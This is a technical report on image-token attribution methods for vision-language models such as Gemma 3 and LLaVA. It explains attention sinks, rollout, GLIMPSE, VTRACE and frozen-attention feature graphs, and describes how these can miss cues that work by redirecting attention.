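# Image-token attribution in vision-language models and the attention shortcuts it can miss

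## How image tokens reach the answer, and what attribution measures

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and generates text. The VLMs discussed here turn the image into a few hundred vectors, called image tokens, which a language model processes along with the text prompt. Image-token attribution estimates how much each image token contributed to a particular answer.

A photograph shows a desk with a plant, a mug and a phone, and a red arrow drawn on the image points at the mug. The prompt asks which object holds a drink: (A) the plant, (B) the mug or (C) the phone. The model answers "B". That answer could depend mainly on the image tokens over the mug, as one would expect, or mainly on those over the arrow. A heat map that highlights the mug would look much the same in either case. The reason lies in how information from the image reaches the answer.

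### From pixels to a logit

Most VLMs have an image encoder, a small connector (here called the projector) and a language decoder. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes these three parts. The numbers below are for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google DeepMind.

Its encoder is a version of SigLIP, a vision transformer with about 400 million parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and the decoder receives 256 vectors. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encoder cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes a 64 by 64 grid, or 4,096 patch vectors, and the model then pools these down to 256. Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025) prints the module listing for the 27B model, which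 has the same encoder, and the listing shows that the pooling is a plain average over blocks of four by four patches. So each image token nominally stands for a block of 56 by 56 pixels. The projector also maps each vector to the decoder's width, and the 256 results join the text tokens in the sequence.

The decoder has 34 layers. At every position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from that vector and adds its output back to it. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which works on each position alone. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the desk example, the model answers "B" because that token has a higher logit than "A" or "C".

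Attribution depends heavily on which positions can attend to which others. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention in Gemma 3 runs in both directions within an image and only backwards everywhere else, so image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them. Their vectors are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and any selection of the mug *because the question is about drinks* has to happen at the text positions. PaliGemma, an earlier Google model, instead uses full attention over the image and question together, so that its image tokens can adapt to the task (*PaliGemma*, 2024).

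Newer models also depart from these numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists maximum image-token counts from 70 to 1,120. The 12B Gemma 4 model replaces the vision encoder with a single matrix that projects patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the decoder's embedding space.

### What one attention head does

Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs together. Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector at position $j$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. For a position $i$ that reads and a position $j$ that it might read from, the head computes

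$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_u \exp(s_{iu})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j .$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ is large when query and key match. The constant $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the mask $M_{ij}$ is $0$ where reading is allowed and $-\infty$ where it isn't. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one, so a position can only gain weight at the expense of others. The head then averages the values by those weights, and $W_O$ writes the result into the residual stream at position $i$. (Real models add details, such as normalisation and position encodings, that don't change the argument.)

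Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that an attention head's computation splits into two separable parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form what they named the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those tokens.

A token can accordingly matter in two ways. Suppose that some piece of the picture changes a head's weight on position $j$ by $\Delta A_{ij}$ and the value there by $\Delta v_j$. The change in what the head picks up from that position is exactly

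$$A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j \;+\; \Delta A_{ij}\, v_j \;+\; \Delta A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j .$$

The first term is the value path, where the content changes but the attention weight doesn't. The second is the query-key path, where the head gives the same content more or less weight. The third is an interaction between the two and doesn't naturally belong to either path.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two paths can differ. Suppose a late head at the final position attends to the three option letters in the prompt, and that attending to a letter with full weight would raise that letter's logit by 6. With equal scores, each letter gets a third of the attention, and the head doesn't favour "B" over "A". If information from the picture then adds 2 to the attention score of "B", its weight rises to about 0.79, the other two fall to about 0.11 each, and the head puts "B" ahead of "A" by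 about 4.1 logits. The picture caused this whole difference, but the head copied only from the letters in the text. A method that treats the attention weights as fixed will therefore assign all 4.1 logits to those letters and none, through this head, to any image token.

The added 2 could have come from either the key or the query in $q_i^\top k_j$. An earlier head may copy "there is a mug here" onto the words of option B, which changes the keys computed at those positions. Or an earlier head may bring the same information to the final position, whose query then matches option B better. An image token also has its own key, which can increase the attention it receives, in which case both paths run through the same token.

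Liu and colleagues write that vision tokens do not modify the keys or values of text tokens. This can be true only within a single layer. Once attention has added image content to the residual stream at a text position, the next layer computes that position's query, key and value from a vector that includes that content.

Heads of roughly this kind exist, but the closest evidence comes from text. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found heads whose scores depended on a "correct answer" feature on the key side. When they suppressed that feature at the right option and injected it at a wrong one, the model's answer changed. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), which also uses text-only input,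 describes two heads that raise their attention to the option the model goes on to choose and lower it on the rest.

The paths are still distinct in Gemma 4, but less cleanly separated. The larger models reuse keys as values in the layers that attend over the whole context, so changing what a token carries in those layers also changes how much attention it receives.

### What an attribution is a number for

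An attribution is a number assigned to an input, or to an internal part of the model, for its contribution to a chosen output. VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), assigns attributions to both image and text tokens for each token the model generates. An attribution means little without a specified target and baseline.

The target is the output value that the attribution is meant to explain. It could be the logit of "B", but a difference of two logits, such as "B" minus "A", is often better because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A token that only makes the model more likely to answer with a letter raises the logits of "A", "B" and "C" together, so it would get a large share of the logit of "B" and almost none of the difference. The choice of the second logit also matters, because the tokens that separate mug from plant may not be the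 ones that separate mug from phone.

Attribution compares the actual input with a baseline, which could be a grey image, a blurred one, the average image token, or the same desk photographed without the arrow. Replacing an image token's vector with zeros makes its key and score zero, but softmax still gives the empty position a share of the head's attention because $\exp(0) = 1$. Masking the token instead sets its score to $-\infty$ and redistributes its share among the other tokens. Both operations are called "removing" a token, but they can produce different attributions for it.

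An image token can contribute to the answer directly or indirectly. Elhage and colleagues use "direct path" for the route by which a token's embedding goes down the residual stream to the logits without passing through any layer. An image token has no such route to the answer, because the logits come from the final position and only attention moves information there. Its most direct contribution is therefore through a single head that copies its content to the final position, from where it goes straight to the logits. All other contributions are indirect. The content may first move to other image tokens or to the words of the question, pass through MLPs, and affect the answer by changing a later head's query. An attribution limited to direct contributions can measure them accurately and still miss most of a token's effect.

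### Why a token's place in the grid can mislead

Once a method has correctly found the image token that mattered most, the usual next step is to highlight the corresponding square of the picture. This assumes that the token encodes the pixels in that square, but it can also carry information from elsewhere in the picture. In Gemma 3, every patch exchanges information with every other patch in the encoder before pooling, and the image tokens also attend to one another in the decoder.

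In some encoders the mismatch is extreme. Certain patch tokens, called outlier tokens, have unusually large norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) found that these tokens were poor inputs for predicting their position and reconstructing their pixels, but better inputs than normal tokens for classifying the whole image, which suggests that global content had replaced their local content. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the same association for CLIP, the family of encoders from which SigLIP descends. The effect isn't universal. The register study found no such outliers in a small DINOv2 model, and in one hierarchical architecture the outliers kept only coarse position information. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a severe case in SigLIP 2. Gemma 3 uses the earlier SigLIP, so this result is only a reason to check its encoder for outlier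 tokens.

However, there is decent evidence that image tokens still carry information about their own part of the image. Liu and colleagues used the values that attention heads in LLaVA-OneVision 7B compute at image positions to pick out the region a phrase refers to. The best head reached an overlap score of 64.8 on the RefCOCO benchmark, against 59.6 for the vectors as they leave the projector. That is the maximum over all heads and layers, so the typical head may do much worse, but the score would be impossible if the content at each position had become entirely unrelated to that part of the image. Segmentation performance peaked around layers 14 and 15 and then dropped steeply, so how reliably a token's grid position indicates its content probably depends on the layer. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) likewise found that differences in position stay clearly encoded through the vision encoder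 of Qwen2-VL-2B, but it also warns that moving the patch grid by a few pixels changes which features a patch boundary splits.

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to discard image tokens after the decoder's fifth layer. With 80% of them gone, the model still scored 68.8 on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. The researchers argue that the remaining tokens had already absorbed information from the discarded ones. If so, a token that looks unimportant in layer 20 may cover pixels that were essential in layer 3.

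### Two meanings of "shortcut"

In machine learning, a shortcut is usually a cue that a model relies on in place of the intended evidence. The arrow on the desk is a shortcut if the model would still have said "B" with the arrow pointing at an empty mug-shaped vase. People who study the insides of networks also use the word for a short route, such as a connection that skips layers. The two senses are independent, since a model can use either a bad cue or good evidence by a route of any length.

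In this report, an *attention shortcut* is a cue that determines the answer by changing where heads attend, with little of its own content copied to the output. This is a working definition, because the literature has no settled term. The arrow would qualify if it made heads attend to the mug, or to the letter "B", while no information about redness or arrows reached the logits. "Little" has no agreed threshold. The definition also leaves open whether the cue is legitimate. If the question were "what does the arrow point at?", relying on the arrow in this way would be correct.

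There is little doubt that attention can determine a VLM's answer. *Gaze Heads* (2026) reports that redirecting fewer than 9% of a model's heads to another part of the image steered the answer to that part 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Because the experimenters set the attention by hand, this result doesn't show how often something in an ordinary image shifts attention enough to change the answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) examines shifts caused by a visual marker. In its task, a model has to match a marked point in one image to the right option in another. When a marker appeared at the location corresponding to a wrong option, that option's attention moved there, and the model could then choose that option.

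Researchers measure the contribution of image tokens in four main ways. Some follow the content that attention heads carry from the image tokens towards the answer, weighting each value by the attention it received. Yang and colleagues build graphs of interpretable features and hold the attention pattern fixed while they compute the links. Kamath and colleagues attribute the attention as well, by finding which parts of the query and the key produced each score. Others change the image, for instance by painting over the arrow, and measure how the answer changes.

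## Following the content that attention carries from image tokens

Since a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, token $j$ contributes $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to position $i$, and these terms add up exactly to the head's output. A token with a large attention weight but a tiny value vector can therefore supply much less than a token with a modest weight and a large value vector. Value-path methods account for this by measuring contribution from weight and value together, and the better ones sum it over every route by which the content could have reached the answer.

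### Raw attention maps and the sinks in them

The simplest attribution uses only one factor of that product, the attention weights from the answering position to the image tokens. It averages these weights over heads, and often over layers, and overlays them on the image as a heat map. A bright square over the mug means that heads at the answering position gave the mug's token a lot of weight.

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high attention weight to the same few image tokens whether the word it was processing was "knife" or "cup". These tokens are attention sinks, which attract attention despite having little to do with the text. They are recognisable because a few fixed dimensions of their residual-stream vectors reach extreme values. In this model, those are dimensions 1415 and 2533, which also reach extreme values in the token that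 opens every text sequence, a well-known sink in language models. Kang and colleagues divide the larger of the two values by the root mean square of the whole vector and call an image token a sink when the ratio is 20 or more. Most image sinks lie in the background of the picture.

When the researchers stopped text tokens from reading the sinks, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it substantially. They measured the norm of the weighted value, $\lVert A_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$, and found it significantly lower for sinks than for other image tokens. Since the weights on sinks are high, the sinks' projected values must be small. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the value vectors themselves. A plausible reason is that a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere, and putting it on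 a token with a small value vector does little harm.

Removing the sinks does no damage either. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 7B averaged 52.7 across the study's benchmarks with all image tokens and 52.8 without the sinks. The attention those sinks had received moved to sinks in the system prompt. The study also describes a large group of "dead" image tokens, which attract little attention and have negligible influence. A raw attention map correctly gives these tokens low scores, but it greatly overstates the influence of the sinks. Sinks and dead tokens together make up about 40% of the image tokens.

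Attention weights are still informative in some layers. Fan and colleagues blocked the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 9 to 15 of LLaVA-1.5 7B, and accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, fell from 61.95% to 54.09%. Blocking the 10% with the least attention left accuracy at 61.93%. In the first two layers, blocking the most attended 10% did not change accuracy. A heat map averaged over the whole decoder therefore includes layers whose weights don't track the evidence.

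### Weight and value together

The *VisiPruner* method can be used to test whether value vectors add useful information. To score an image token, Fan and colleagues set its attention weight to zero in every head and measure how far the attention output at the last input position moves. The formula leaves the other weights unchanged, so this distance is the size of the token's weighted value. Keeping only the tokens with large scores, about ten of 576 on average, gave 31.9 on MM-Vet, a benchmark that calls for longer answers. Keeping the ten tokens with the most attention from the final text position gave 25.4. The gap was much smaller on GQA (61.3 against 60.3) and negligible on POPE, which asks whether an object is present (86.1 against 85.9). The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of value vectors, because the value-based method also picks the layer at which to prune, while the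 attention-based one always used layer 16.

*Beyond Attention Maps* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from medical images. The researchers collected pairs of scans of the same patient, one plain and one taken with a contrast agent. The anatomy is in the same place in both, but the enhanced scan shows cues that the plain one lacks. They selected questions that a fine-tuned model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the enhanced one. In both Qwen3-VL and MedGemma, the share of attention that went to the image was nearly identical at each layer for both scans, and the maps over the image were very similar, so someone comparing the heat maps would have had little reason to expect different answers.

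The researchers then moved either the attention weights or the image tokens' values from one run into the other, in all layers, and left the other component as it was. The changes in accuracy on liver CT, in percentage points, were:

| Model | What they transferred | Enhanced into plain | Plain into enhanced |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL | attention weights | +22.36 | −8.02 |
| Qwen3-VL | values | +37.55 | −24.89 |
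| MedGemma | attention weights | +34.76 | −12.30 |
| MedGemma | values | +57.75 | −32.09 |

Values had the larger effect in every comparison. Most of that effect remained when the researchers added noise to the plain scan's attention weights. At 50% noise, enhanced values still raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 32.07 points. Changing the values can therefore change the model's answer while the attention map stays almost the same.

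However, the table also shows that transferring the attention weights alone changed accuracy by 8 to 35 points, so two maps can look alike and still differ enough to change the model's answers. The choice of questions probably inflates all of these numbers. Every answer from the plain scan was wrong, so changing an answer could only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. The average probability of the correct answer moved by at most 5.46 points, which suggests that many of the answers were close to a tie. Contrast agents also change how tissue looks without moving it, so this setting favours values over attention weights. A drawn arrow, which may work mainly by redirecting attention, could give a different result.

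Tokens that receive little attention can matter through their values too. In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) studied this in the vision encoder. For the 25% of tokens with the least attention, they divided the group's share of the attention output by its share of the attention weight. The ratio rose sharply in the middle layers, where attention concentrates on a few tokens. Such a ratio can become large just because its denominator is close to zero, so their intervention experiments are better evidence. Replacing those tokens' values with the image's average value, in the middle layers only, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an absent object from 45.0% to 30.8%. Doing the same to random tokens cut it only to 39.6%. An F1 score for how well the captions cover the real objects barely changed, from 74.2 to 74.1.

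This doesn't contradict the finding about dead tokens, because Kim and colleagues changed what the encoder passes on, while dead tokens are those the decoder doesn't need. But a small attention weight is not enough to rule a token out, and attribution that starts at the decoder's input can't detect influence inside the encoder.

### From rollout to GLIMPSE

Weight and value describe one head in one layer, so an attribution that covers indirect contributions also has to combine layers.

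Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, was an early way to do this. *Tracing the Evidence* gives the recipe. Average the attention matrix over the heads in each layer, mix it half and half with the identity matrix, normalise the rows and multiply the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)} .$$

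The identity matrix represents what each position keeps of its own vector. With two layers, rollout computes the entry of $R$ for the final position and the mug's token by multiplying how much the final position read from each intermediate position in layer 2 by how much that intermediate position read from the mug's token in layer 1, then adding the products. This covers indirect routes but still ignores the values. Rollout also produces the same map for every logit, so it can't separate support for "B" from support for "A".

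Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed both problems in 2021 by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the chosen logit $z$ would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. The chain rule shows what this does. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output at position $i$, then

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij}\; g_i^\top W_O v_j .$$

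The right-hand side is the same weighted value, measured along the direction that raises the logit. A sink with a tiny value vector gets a tiny score no matter how much attention it receives. The method drops negative products, averages over heads, and carries the resulting relevance from layer to layer.

The original work predates current VLMs, and later methods adapt it to models that write whole sentences. The supplement to *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* computes the gradients from a loss on selected output tokens and combines only the last few layers, which makes the result more stable. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, covers the full response. For every generated token, GLIMPSE

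- multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and keeps the positive part;
- combines the heads, giving more influence to those whose attention falls where the gradients are positive;
- accumulates relevance through the layers, giving more influence to layers with large gradients and to later layers in general.

It then averages the maps of all generated tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the model was confident in and that relate closely to the prompt. The method requires one forward pass plus one backward pass per generated token.

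The preference for later layers is a design choice that may not suit every model. When Fan and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to image tokens in layers 27 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5 7B, the GQA score fell by only 0.2 points, compared with about 10 points when they did so in layers 9 to 15. Shen notes that large gradients can override the preference, but by default it favors the wrong layers for a model like this one.

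GLIMPSE's main result is how closely its maps match human attention. On VQA-HAT, a dataset of human attention maps for visual questions, it beat earlier methods by over 46% in rank correlation and by 71% in a score of how strongly the map highlights the places people looked. This is weak evidence that the maps are faithful to the model. If the model answered "B" because of the arrow but people looked at the mug, a faithful map would match human attention less closely than an unfaithful map that highlighted the mug.

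### VTRACE

VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, is the most complete version of the value-path view. It is designed for models that reason in words before they answer. In these models, an image token may influence a word in the reasoning, such as "badge", and that word may influence the answer several sentences later.

It starts with a matrix of direct contributions between every pair of tokens. Write $f_j = W_O v_j$ for what a head would copy from token $j$ at full weight, and $\Delta_i$ for everything the attention block adds at position $i$. VTRACE subtracts from $f_j$ the average over all input tokens of the same modality, image or text, which gives $\tilde f_j$. Without this step, a component that all image tokens share would count in favour of each of them. The contribution of $j$ to $i$ is then

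$$W_{j \to i} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\Big[\sum_h A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij} \big\langle \tilde f^{(\ell,h)}_j,\, \Delta^{(\ell)}_i \big\rangle \Big]_+}{\big\lVert \Delta^{(\ell)}_i \big\rVert} .$$

The inner product is large when the token's distinctive content points the same way as the total update, and the bracket $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative results with zero. VTRACE uses no gradients, so it explains what a position received but not why one logit was higher than another.

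The next step adds up the indirect routes. Suppose that an image token contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.4 to "badge", and that "badge" contributes 0.5 to the answer. The total is $0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, most of it indirect. For all tokens at once, VTRACE divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat W$ and sums its powers, where the power $\hat W^\tau$ contains all routes of $\tau$ steps:

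$$R = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1} \gamma^\tau \hat W^\tau = (I - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - I .$$

The factor $\gamma$ can give longer routes less weight, but its default is 1. The closed form is exact because contributions only run from earlier to later tokens, so no route among $T$ tokens can have more than $T-1$ steps. A token's score is its total contribution to the chosen outputs, multiplied by one plus the total it receives from earlier tokens. A token on many routes therefore scores higher than one that only starts them.

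Because $W$ averages over layers, the sum includes routes whose second read happened in an earlier layer than the first, even though no information could have travelled along them within a single pass. This problem is milder between generated words, because each word the model writes re-enters at the bottom layer and can carry earlier results with it.

Finally, VTRACE puts image and text scores on one scale. It replaces all image tokens with padding, then all prompt-text tokens, then both, and records each time how far the log-probability of the response falls. Call these drops $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. The image's share of the joint effect is its Shapley value, the average of what it adds alone and what it adds on top of the text:

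$$\phi_I = \tfrac12 \left( D_I + D_{IT} - D_T \right).$$

For example, if the drops are 3, 5 and 6, the image gets 2 and the text gets 4. VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by the same factor so that their total is half the text's total. This doesn't change the ranking of the image tokens.

One example in the paper is a photograph of an officer in a cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap's patch 164th of 176. Following only the strongest route raised it to 51st, and summing all routes raised it to 2nd.

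The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B on six visual reasoning benchmarks: MMStar, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse and VisualPuzzles. Further tests used Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-8B. The comparison covered seven baselines but not GLIMPSE. Four were attention rollout, ReAGent (which replaces tokens and measures the effect on the output), HETA (gradients with second-order terms) and AttnLRP (relevance propagation with a special rule for the softmax). The other three, IFR, FlowTracer and FlashTrace, trace information flow between tokens.

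To test a ranking, the researchers blurred the parts of the image behind the top-ranked tokens, re-encoded the image and measured how likely the model still found its original response. The deletion score is the area under the curve of that likelihood as more tokens are blurred, so lower is better. For the insertion score, they started from a fully blurred image and restored the tokens in the same order, so higher is better. In the joint version, which also ranks and removes words of the prompt, VTRACE improved insertion by 7.1% and deletion by 18.0% on average over the best baseline for each benchmark. For image tokens alone, it improved insertion by 6.8% and deletion by 9.3%. On MathVista, joint insertion rose from 0.574 to 0.647 and deletion fell from 0.241 to 0.178.

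Most of the gain came from summing indirect routes. Removing them lowered joint insertion from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing mean subtraction lowered it only to 0.599 and removing calibration only to 0.602. Values seem to matter less on these tests than expected from the argument for using them. Rollout, which ignores values, had the best image-only insertion score of the seven baselines on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, although it did worse than several others on deletion.

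### What a measured weight leaves out

Rollout and VTRACE both use the attention weight $A_{ij}$ recorded from one run. This weight determines how much credit token $j$ gets for its content, but the tokens that influenced the weight get no credit for doing so. Of the three terms in the earlier equation for a change in a head's output, these methods track $A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j$ but not $\Delta A_{ij}\, v_j$.

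In the desk example, suppose that the arrow's tokens supply 1% of what attention adds at the position of option B, and that this 1% happens to match what a later head responds to. It raises that head's score for "B" by 2, which is enough to create the whole lead of about 4.1 logits. VTRACE finds the route from the arrow through option B to the answer, but it multiplies the arrow's contribution of about 1% by option B's contribution to the answer. The arrow therefore gets roughly a hundredth of the credit for a lead that wouldn't exist without it. A different 1%, irrelevant to the later head, could receive just as much credit.

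Calibration can't fix this. Masking the whole image lets attention change, so the image's total share does include effects on where heads attend. But VTRACE then divides that total among the image tokens in proportion to their value-path scores, so the arrow still gets too little. The deletion and insertion tests also let attention change, and in principle they would give a lower score to a ranking that missed the arrow. However, they average over ordinary benchmark questions, and a good average is weak evidence that the ranking is right when a small cue redirects attention.

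Attention sinks also show a gap between the weight a token receives and the content it contributes. When Fan and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to any of the 576 image tokens in the first two layers, GQA accuracy fell from 61.95 to 57.41. When they instead moved all the attention the image had received onto one image token, accuracy returned to 61.98. The model needed a token to absorb the attention in those layers, but the choice of token made little difference. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the sinks' attention to other image tokens. Doing this in heads selected for their focus on the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA score from 62.0 to 63.5, but doing it in all heads at once left the model unable to produce usable responses. A sink's weighted value is close to zero, but the attention it receives leaves less weight for other tokens.

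Methods that use gradients of the attention weights, such as GLIMPSE, capture somewhat more because an ordinary backward pass runs through all later layers, including their softmaxes. An early head that copied the arrow's content to option B can therefore get credit if that content changed a later score. The credit depends on how steep the later softmax is at that point and can vanish when the softmax is saturated. Within each head, these methods assign the product $A_{ij}\,\partial z/\partial A_{ij}$ entirely to token $j$, which the head read from. The product measures how much the weight mattered but doesn't divide the weight among the parts of the query and key that produced it.

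## Feature graphs that hold the attention pattern fixed

A heat map gives each image token a number, but it doesn't show what the model did with the token's content. An attribution graph gives more detail about a single prompt. Its nodes are tokens, internal features and output logits, and its edges are attributions. For the desk photograph, the graph might show image tokens activating a feature for mugs, which activates a feature for drinks, which raises the logit of "B".

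Researchers who build these graphs hold the attention pattern fixed while they compute the edges. The graphs therefore have the same limitation as rollout and VTRACE, but here researchers accept it deliberately because fixing the pattern has a clear mathematical benefit.

### Why researchers freeze attention

A weighted sum is easy to divide into contributions, because each input contributes its value times its coefficient. But there is no single correct way to split a product between its two inputs. Attention involves such products and a softmax, so a logit is not a weighted sum of the token vectors.

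The model can be made linear around a single prompt. Researchers run it once, record the attention weights and the number by which each normalisation step divides, and treat these values as constants. Each head's output, $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, is then linear in the vectors $x_j$ it reads. They also replace the MLPs with units that are linear as long as the same units stay active. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) use this construction in *DifFRACT* on models that generate images. They point out that the whole model becomes an affine function (a linear one plus a constant) of the input embeddings and the active features, so the input to any feature decomposes exactly into contributions from these plus a constant.

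Elhage and colleagues had earlier analysed small attention-only models with their attention patterns fixed. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda extended the approach to models with MLPs. They calculated a token's contribution through a head by multiplying the attention it received by the match between its content and the later feature, and they took the attention as given. The current method comes from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe freezing the attention pattern as a way to split the problem into two steps. The first is to explain what the model does given the pattern, which is all their graphs cover, and the second is to explain the pattern itself.

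### How to build a graph

The units that replace an MLP layer belong to a transcoder, a wide network trained to predict the layer's output from its input:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, a(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry $a_n$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector $e_n$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines which inputs activate it. Its decoder vector $d_n$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it writes to the residual stream. Training keeps all but a few features at zero on any input, which makes it easier to identify what each feature responds to.

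A sparse autoencoder uses the same two formulas but reconstructs an activation from that activation itself. It can show which features are present after an MLP, but not which earlier features caused them, because the MLP's nonlinearity lies between them. A transcoder replaces that nonlinearity, and its features are about as easy to interpret. When Dunefsky and Chlenski's team rated 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the autoencoder.

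Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace, however. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with transcoders, the most likely next token matched the original model's for only about half of their test prompts. For a given prompt they therefore add back the difference $\varepsilon = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$ as an error node. This makes the activations and logits match the original model exactly, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so routes can't be traced back past them.

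The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a "virtual weight":

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = e_t^\top J\, d_s .$$

Here $J$ is the derivative of the later residual-stream vector with respect to the earlier one, with the recorded quantities held constant. It covers every route through residual connections and attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature. The target's input before its ReLU is then

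$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s E_{s \to t},$$

where $b_t$ collects the constants and the sum includes token embeddings and error nodes.

Suppose a mug feature at an image token has activation 4, and a single head connects it to a feature at the final position. The head gives the image token a weight of 0.25, and at full weight each unit of the mug feature's activation would contribute 1.2 to the later feature. The edge is then $4 \times 0.25 \times 1.2 = 1.2$. If the arrow doubles the head's attention weight on the mug token to 0.5, the edge becomes 2.4. The mug feature gets credit for the entire increase and the arrow gets none, although the sum is still exact.

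An edge can combine many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a case in which accounting for 80% of the attribution took more than forty heads of a model with ordinary attention.

The full graph may have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one, and add up the strengths of all paths to the logits, using the same kind of matrix series as VTRACE. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

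Finally, they group similar features by hand. For example, a prompt containing the word "Digital" activated three features for that word in different cases and contexts, although only its first letter mattered for the task. They tried automatic clustering, but no method they found could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces this manual work.

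### What the Anthropic team left out

Ameisen and colleagues state that their graphs show what information moves between positions but "not why the model moved that information". They give several examples from text.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has to complete "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. In another, the model has to pick the year the Second World War ended, a question that Kamath and colleagues later used to study attention scores. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The team found many cases in which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless".

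This limitation also affects how they check the graphs. In their perturbation experiments, they suppress a feature and measure how the others respond, but they keep the attention pattern at its original values. Over 20 prompts, the influence the graphs predicted between features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. That is fairly good evidence about the routes the graphs include, but it can't be evidence that these are the important routes, because the experiment blocks the same ones that the graphs omit. Mazur and colleagues instead let every other layer run as usual when they change a feature, so their interventions include effects on attention, although one can't tell from the final image how much of the change came from those effects.

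Later software has the same problem. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training transcoders and computing graphs, lists frozen attention first among its limitations.

### Attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B

Yang and colleagues adapted the method to Gemma 3 4B. They trained one transcoder for each MLP layer of the decoder and kept the 48 most active features at each position. The training set contained 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens each, 144,000 captioned ImageNet images, and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

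The researchers built the graphs with the same thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, and with at most 7,500 feature nodes. Building a graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100. To interpret a graph with roughly 1,000 features, they first collect the examples that activate each feature, which takes about 20 GPU-hours, and then people have to label and group the features. For features that are active on image tokens, the researchers also consult rollout maps from the vision encoder, which sometimes fail to locate the relevant region.

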